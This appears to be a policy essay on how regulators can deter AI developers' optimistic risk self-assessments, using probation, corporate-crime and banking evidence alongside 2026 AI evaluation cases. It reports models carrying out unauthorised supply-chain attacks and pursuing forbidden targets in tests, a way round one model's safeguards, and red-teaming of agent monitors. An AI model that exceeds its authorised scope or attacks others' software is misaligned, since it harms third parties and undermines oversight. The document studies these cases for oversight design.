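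The best-known test of swift punishment is HOPE, a probation programme that began in Hawaii in 2004. Under ordinary probation, people could fail many drug tests before a judge sent them to prison for months or years. *Managing Drug Involved Probationers with Swift and Certain Sanctions* (Hawken and Kleiman, 2009) reports that new HOPE participants took random drug tests about six times a month, and that every violation led to a hearing, usually within 72 hours, and typically a few days in jail. Judges learned that longer terms worked no better. Officers asked the judge to modify a person's probation rather than revoke it, which required a two-page form instead of a long report.

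Bulman reports the first results in *Hawaii HOPE*. In a one-year randomised trial, 21% of HOPE participants had a new arrest, compared with 47% of people on ordinary probation. The rates of positive drug tests were 13% and 46% respectively.

A larger trial then randomly assigned 1,504 people in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas to HOPE or ordinary probation. *Rigorous Multi-Site Evaluation Finds HOPE Probation Model Offers No Advantage* (2018), from NIJ, the US Justice Department's research agency, reports that 40% of the HOPE group and 44% of the ordinary probation group had new arrests, and that 28% of the HOPE group and 26% of the other group had new convictions. The researchers concluded that HOPE did not reduce reoffending.

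Hawken and Kleiman had warned that other places might not carry out the programme as well as Hawaii did. According to CrimeSolutions, the department's database of programme ratings, the four sites followed most of the model, but not all of them brought violators to court quickly. The delays may explain part of the difference. But even the Hawaiian result doesn't isolate the effect of speed, because HOPE also made detection and punishment far more certain.

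The four-site trial did find improvements in things that probation officers checked closely. Only 30% of the HOPE group missed an appointment, compared with 44% of the others, and HOPE participants were less likely to test positive for drugs after a year. An AI regulator might see the same pattern. If it retested every developer's biological assessments within weeks, those assessments would probably become more careful, but the rest might not.

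### From probationers to companies

Hawken and Kleiman attribute HOPE's success partly to its participants, since crime attracts impulsive people, who pay little attention to distant threats. A large developer has finance staff who can put a value on a loss three years away, so a short delay should weaken the threat less for the developer than for someone addicted to methamphetamine.

Studies of companies are a closer match. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) combined 80 estimates from 58 studies of corporate crime. On their own, neither laws nor punitive sanctions had a significant deterrent effect on companies. Regulatory policy, which includes inspections, had a significant effect, though not in every type of study. Combinations of measures had the most consistent effect.

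An earlier review by the same team, *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014), found that regulatory policy had a consistent effect only on individuals, with contradictory results for companies. The less rigorous studies also tended to find larger effects. Neither review measures the speed of punishment separately, so the corporate evidence favours regular inspection but doesn't show how much a delay of one or five years would matter.

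Nagin notes that when German forces arrested Denmark's entire police force in September 1944, robberies rose sharply but fraud was less affected. An optimistic risk assessment is more like fraud than robbery, which is another reason to be cautious about applying the policing evidence here. To deter optimistic assessments, an inspector has to read the paperwork and repeat the tests.

### How long errors take to surface

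In banking, the lag depends on what the model predicts. A bank that reports its VaR 25% too low has its fifth exception after about six months on average. Understated loan risk takes longer to detect. Suppose a bank has 1,000 similar loans and reports a 1% yearly chance of default when the true figure is 1.5%. It can expect 15 defaults in the first year, but an honest bank whose loans had a 1% risk would have about an 8% chance of 15 or more. Three years of data would reduce that chance to below 1% if defaults were independent. In practice, defaults cluster in recessions, so the bank could also blame the recession. The German loan study needed several years of defaults to show its pattern.

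The table lists four AI assessments from 2026 that outsiders later tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, produced two of the findings and also supplied the evidence on GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Developer's assessment | Published | Outside finding | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Fable 5's safeguards were strong enough for public release | 9 June | Amazon researchers found a way round them | By 12 June | Disputed |
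| OpenAI: GPT-5.6's cyber capability was below "Critical" | 26 June | GPT-5.6 Sol failed AISI's hardest network test | 1 December | Consistent |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra's cyber capability was "Critical" | 1 September | GPT-6 Astra passed the same test | 1 December | Supported |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra stayed within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol | 3 September | AISI found more unauthorised attacks in one set of simulations | 28 September | Partly contradicted |

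In the third case, OpenAI gave its own model, Astra, a severe rating. OpenAI's framework calls a model "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September. In expert-led tests, Astra had combined unknown flaws in a hardened browser into an attack that ran commands on the underlying computer. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards.

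AISI then tested Astra on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that took five months to build and had no deliberately planted way in. Astra broke into it in all 11 runs that finished, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in all 12, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI said the results supported OpenAI's rating. In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI stresses that the models' cyber safeguards were off, so the results show what the models can do, not what ordinary users can get them to do. A setup error also gave the models some extra access at the start.

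A test on one simulated network can't prove that a model could break into many real ones. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that Astra's success rate on hard challenges was 39%, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top "Elite" category.

OpenAI reported the high risk with no revocable permission at stake, even though the rating required it to add safeguards and limit access. This shows that developers don't always choose optimistic assessments. But a "Critical" rating also advertises a powerful model, and OpenAI could expect government testers to examine Astra soon. The case therefore doesn't show that developers would be as candid about risks that nobody else can test.

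In the fourth case, the optimism seems to come more from the choice of method. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) said that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. On 28 September, AISI reported that Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of its own simulations, more often than earlier OpenAI models (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). Such attacks plant malicious code in software that other people's programs rely on. Other outside tests had revealed breaches of scope by about 8 September (Gooding, *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*). OpenAI's and AISI's results can both be right, since they come from different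 tests, and there is no evidence that OpenAI knew what AISI would find.

Developers sometimes discover such problems themselves, though perhaps only after an accident. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI designed a test with tempting but forbidden targets. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, pursued them in 56% of runs. OpenAI published this result on 1 September, almost eight weeks after releasing the model to the public.

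These lags range from a few days to five months, far shorter than the lags for loans. But every assessment in the table dates from June 2026 or later, so no lag could have exceeded six months, and an error that takes three years to surface could not appear. The four cases also concern abilities and behaviour that a tester can provoke on demand. Nobody has checked a developer's estimate of how likely its model is to contribute to a mass-casualty attack.

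### When the error surfaces too late

OpenAI had launched GPT-6.2 Astra about two weeks before AISI published its result for GPT-6 Astra. When developers replace models this quickly, the faulty assessment may concern a model that few people still use, so the regulator has less to gain from acting. In the theory section's example, revocation avoided $300 million of harm, and q was one third. If half of that harm came from a faulty model that is no longer in use, the regulator will tolerate only $50 million of disruption instead of $200 million, and q falls to about 8%. Delay therefore weakens the threat more than discounting alone would.

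A regulator could reply that revocation is about the developer's judgement, and the same people will probably assess the next model. That is a good argument if the regulator can still prove the error, which requires access to the old model and its test records. Investigators of the Hugging Face break-in could not query the model involved, even though they arrived within weeks. A permission could require developers to keep every assessed model available for testing for several years after they retire it.

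The people responsible may also have left their posts by the time an error is discovered. OpenAI announced its preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks, in October 2023 and moved the team's first head to other work the following July. Suppose a manager has a 20% chance of leaving each year and doesn't care what happens to the company afterwards. The manager has a 64% chance of still being there after two years and a 33% chance after five. If the manager also applies the example's annual discount factor of 0.8, a loss two years away counts for 41% of its value in the manager's decision, compared with 64% in the company's.

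In the extreme case, only a rare catastrophe can reveal the error. Suppose an optimistic assessment hides a 1 in 100 yearly risk of catastrophe, after which the regulator will certainly revoke the permission. Even if the permission keeps its $2 billion value indefinitely, the expected loss from revocation has a present value of only about $77 million, compared with a gain of $400 million from optimism. In reality, the threat would be even weaker, because losing the permission would add almost nothing to the other consequences for the developer. After a disaster that killed thousands, it would face lawsuits, criminal investigations and probably a shutdown, and the legislature might abolish self-assessment for everyone. Revocation would also come too late to protect the victims.

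### Assessors inside the developer

A regulator that wants to punish errors before they cause harm needs another way to find them. One way is to place outside assessors inside the company, with roughly the same access as employees. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two attempts. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities that the company hadn't known about. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They lacked direct access to relevant infrastructure data, and had so much material to review that they left much of the analysis to unreliable AI agents.

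The first case is encouraging because one person found real flaws before they caused a known accident, but it doesn't show whether an assessor's presence makes a developer more honest. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to host such assessors, but neither has to. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous access, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a way to take unresolved concerns to the board. They also want assessors to control their own reports, so that a developer can remove sensitive details but not bad news.

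Assessors who work close to the evidence can catch errors early only if they examine it and are willing to challenge the company hosting them. In January 2012, JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office adopted a new model that halved its reported value at risk, an estimate of potential trading losses. About 65 federal examiners worked at the bank, but a Senate subcommittee found that they had not questioned the change at the time. The bank abandoned the model in May, and losses on the office's trades eventually reached at least $6.2 billion.

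### Reports from developers and their staff

Mandatory incident reports cost the regulator less. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But a duty to report doesn't guarantee a prompt or complete report. Everhart and colleagues (2025) examined more than four million US reports of problems with medical devices. Manufacturers filed roughly 71% of them within the legal limit of 30 days, but took over six months after learning of the problem to file about 9%. Uber's first report about photo fraud in London didn't mention the fraud. Incident reports also reveal an error only after it has caused an incident.

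An employee can reveal an optimistic assessment on the day the company files it. SB 53 protects staff who work on catastrophic risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies and found that employees exposed 17% of them, more than auditors or the Securities and Exchange Commission. In health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, the figure was 41%. This suggests that rewards help, and SB 53 offers none. Whistleblowers are unlikely to expose sincere overconfidence, though, because nobody inside the company thinks there is anything to report.

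### Pay that the company can take back

If a company holds back part of a manager's bonus for several years, or keeps the right to reclaim it, a manager who signs an optimistic assessment can still lose money after moving to a competitor. Since 2015, British rules have required banks to keep the right to reclaim bonuses for at least seven years. In 2017, the American bank Wells Fargo reclaimed $75 million from a chief executive and a head of retail banking who had already left, because staff had opened accounts without customers' permission.

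The Wells Fargo case shows that a company can recover pay, but the threat of losing it had not prevented the misconduct, and the board acted after a public scandal. In theoretical work, Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2022) find that moderate deferral of pay can make bank managers more careful in some conditions, but very long deferral backfires. Managers value distant pay less, so rewarding careful work becomes more expensive for the bank, and it settles for less care. For AI, deferring pay for two or three years would cover many errors that later tests can reveal, but no practical period would cover a once-a-century catastrophe.

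### Permissions that expire

A permission could also, like Uber's London licences, expire after a fixed period, such as a year, unless the regulator renewed it. To revoke an open-ended permission, the regulator must find an error, build a case and defend it against the developer's lawyers. If the permission has an expiry date, the developer must show by then that its assessments have been reliable, or lose the permission without the regulator having to act. Doubtful evidence and missing records then hurt the developer. A regulator that wants to spare the developer has to sign a renewal, and will share the blame if the assessments turn out to be wrong.

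Drug regulation shows both the appeal and a weakness of permissions that expire by default. The US Food and Drug Administration approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011 on condition that the manufacturer ran a further trial. In 2019 that trial found no benefit, but the manufacturer contested withdrawal and the agency did not complete it until April 2023. In the European Union, conditional approvals last one year unless renewed. The EU's medicines agency recommended in September 2023 against renewing the approval of Translarna, a drug for muscular dystrophy, but the approval continued during re-examinations until the European Commission ended it in March 2025. Expiry shifts the burden to the company only if the permission lapses during a dispute. An AI regulator could make such a lapse tolerable by applying the default requirements only to new models.

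Renewal can also shorten the discovery lag. The regulator could require the developer to assess the past year's models again with the latest tests, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 Sol, and have an outsider repeat some of the work. Suppose this raises p in the theory section's example from 30% to 60%, with a lag of one year. The developer then does better by being honest if q is above 0.42, instead of 0.83.

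Renewal can easily become a formality, because refusing it causes the same disruption as revocation. An unpredictable regulator creates the opposite problem by sometimes refusing honest developers. If the developer in the example releases one model a year and has only an 80% chance of each renewal even if it is honest, its expected savings on the next five models fall from $2 billion to about $1.1 billion. That is less than the $1.33 billion needed for deterrence even when revocation is certain and immediate.
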